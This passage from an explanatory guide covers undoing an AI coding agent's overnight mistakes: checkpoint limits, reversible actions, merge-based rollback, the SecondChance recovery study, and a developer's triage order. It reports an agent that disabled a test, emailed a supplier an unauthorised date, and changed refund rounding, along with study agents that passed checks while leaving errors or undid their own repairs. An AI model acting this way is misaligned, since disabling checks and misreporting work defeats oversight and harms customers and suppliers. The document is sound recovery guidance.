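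Claude Code's checkpoints would be of limited use after the overnight run. If the developer gave all the instructions in one message at 18:00, the only checkpoint would date from before the work began, and restoring it would discard the whole night's edits. Anthropic's guide for programmers who build their own agents describes how to keep several restore points, so that a user can keep an early change and undo a later one. But going back to a restore point can't remove the rounding change from 03:05 and keep the next five hours of work. For that, the developer has to reverse the single edit, usually with a version control system such as Git.

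The checkpoints also leave out files the agent changed through operating-system commands, most edits by helper agents, and most changes made outside the session. They don't restore a database on another server either.

*Revisable by Design* calls an action *a* reversible if some other action *a*⁻¹ cancels it, so that

*a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* = no change

where the action on the right happens first. This works if nothing happens in between. If a colleague makes a change *b* after the agent's action, the user wants a stronger result:

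*a*⁻¹ ∘ *b* ∘ *a* = *b*

In other words, the agent's change should disappear and the colleague's should remain. Restoring an old snapshot removes both.

In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with small text files, someone else edited each file after the agent had. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery.

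To restore something exactly, the system must have a complete record of the earlier state, and the person or agent restoring it must have the authority to do so. It also requires that no outside party has seen the change or acted on it. Once someone at a supplier has read an email, the developer can only send a correction. A payment usually can't be undone exactly because the payer has no authority over the account that now holds the money. A refund returns the money, but the recipient may already have shipped the goods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that classifies 435 works, calls such effects external commitments, which the agent no longer fully owns. Those works cover rollback less than any other stage of managing an agent's stored information.

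### Correcting one step and continuing

Users can tell the agent to fix a mistake and carry on, instead of undoing it themselves. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this in *SecondChance* by having 12 AI models continue from 129 states saved just after an agent had made a real error. The models were given either no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, or a description of the error with guidance on repairing it.

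To recover completely, an agent had to repair the error without damaging anything else and finish the task. If there was a user, it also had to tell them about the error and follow the rules for the job. The best model did this 16% of the time without help and 27% with repair guidance. In one set of tasks, telling the agent that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. For errors in that set with a known fix, repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but only 37 of the 70 were complete recoveries.

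These low rates partly reflect the choice of errors and models. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight. The researchers had proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix, and they didn't know whether another 57 could be fixed. With guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely from 13 of 18 customer-service errors that had a known fix.

An agent can finish the task without repairing the mistake. In tasks involving personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, sometimes a duplicate payment. Agents also undid their own repairs in 10 of 57 runs in which open-weight models had corrected an error with guidance. The user should therefore check the repair again at the end of the run.

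For the overnight run, "Something is wrong with the refunds, please fix it" would probably be too vague. It would be better to identify the rounding change in entry 774, have the agent reverse only that edit and switch the test back on, and forbid it to contact anyone or switch on the new database. The developer could then compare the part-refund invoices independently.

### What the developer should do first

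At 08:00 the developer should put the agent in its safe state, in which the old database serves customers and outgoing messages are on hold. This takes seconds and prevents new problems while the developer deals with existing ones.

The email comes next, because the supplier may already be acting on it. The developer doesn't yet know whether the new system will be ready by Monday, the date in the email. The developer could ask the supplier to change nothing until the company confirms the date, which would limit the damage without making another promise that might prove wrong.

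The developer can then turn to the disabled test. Switching it back on doesn't fix anything by itself, so the developer should also run it, review the rounding change and compare the ten part-refund invoices, as planned the evening before. If the new rounding is wrong, the developer should reverse only that edit and check the work that followed, since the agent may have built later changes on the same rule. If the rounding is right and the test is out of date, the developer should correct the test.

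The two open decisions can wait until the refunds are right. One is whether to keep invoices older than seven years, and the developer can already ask the accounts department whether anyone still uses them. The invoices should stay until accounts has answered, because deleting them can't be undone.

Shutting down the old database should come last, after the developer has switched on the new one, warned the accounts department and confirmed the date with the supplier. The old database then remains available as a fallback until the licence expires, but it becomes less useful with every invoice the new system issues. If the company had to go back to it after a week, that week's invoices would be lost unless someone had copied them across.
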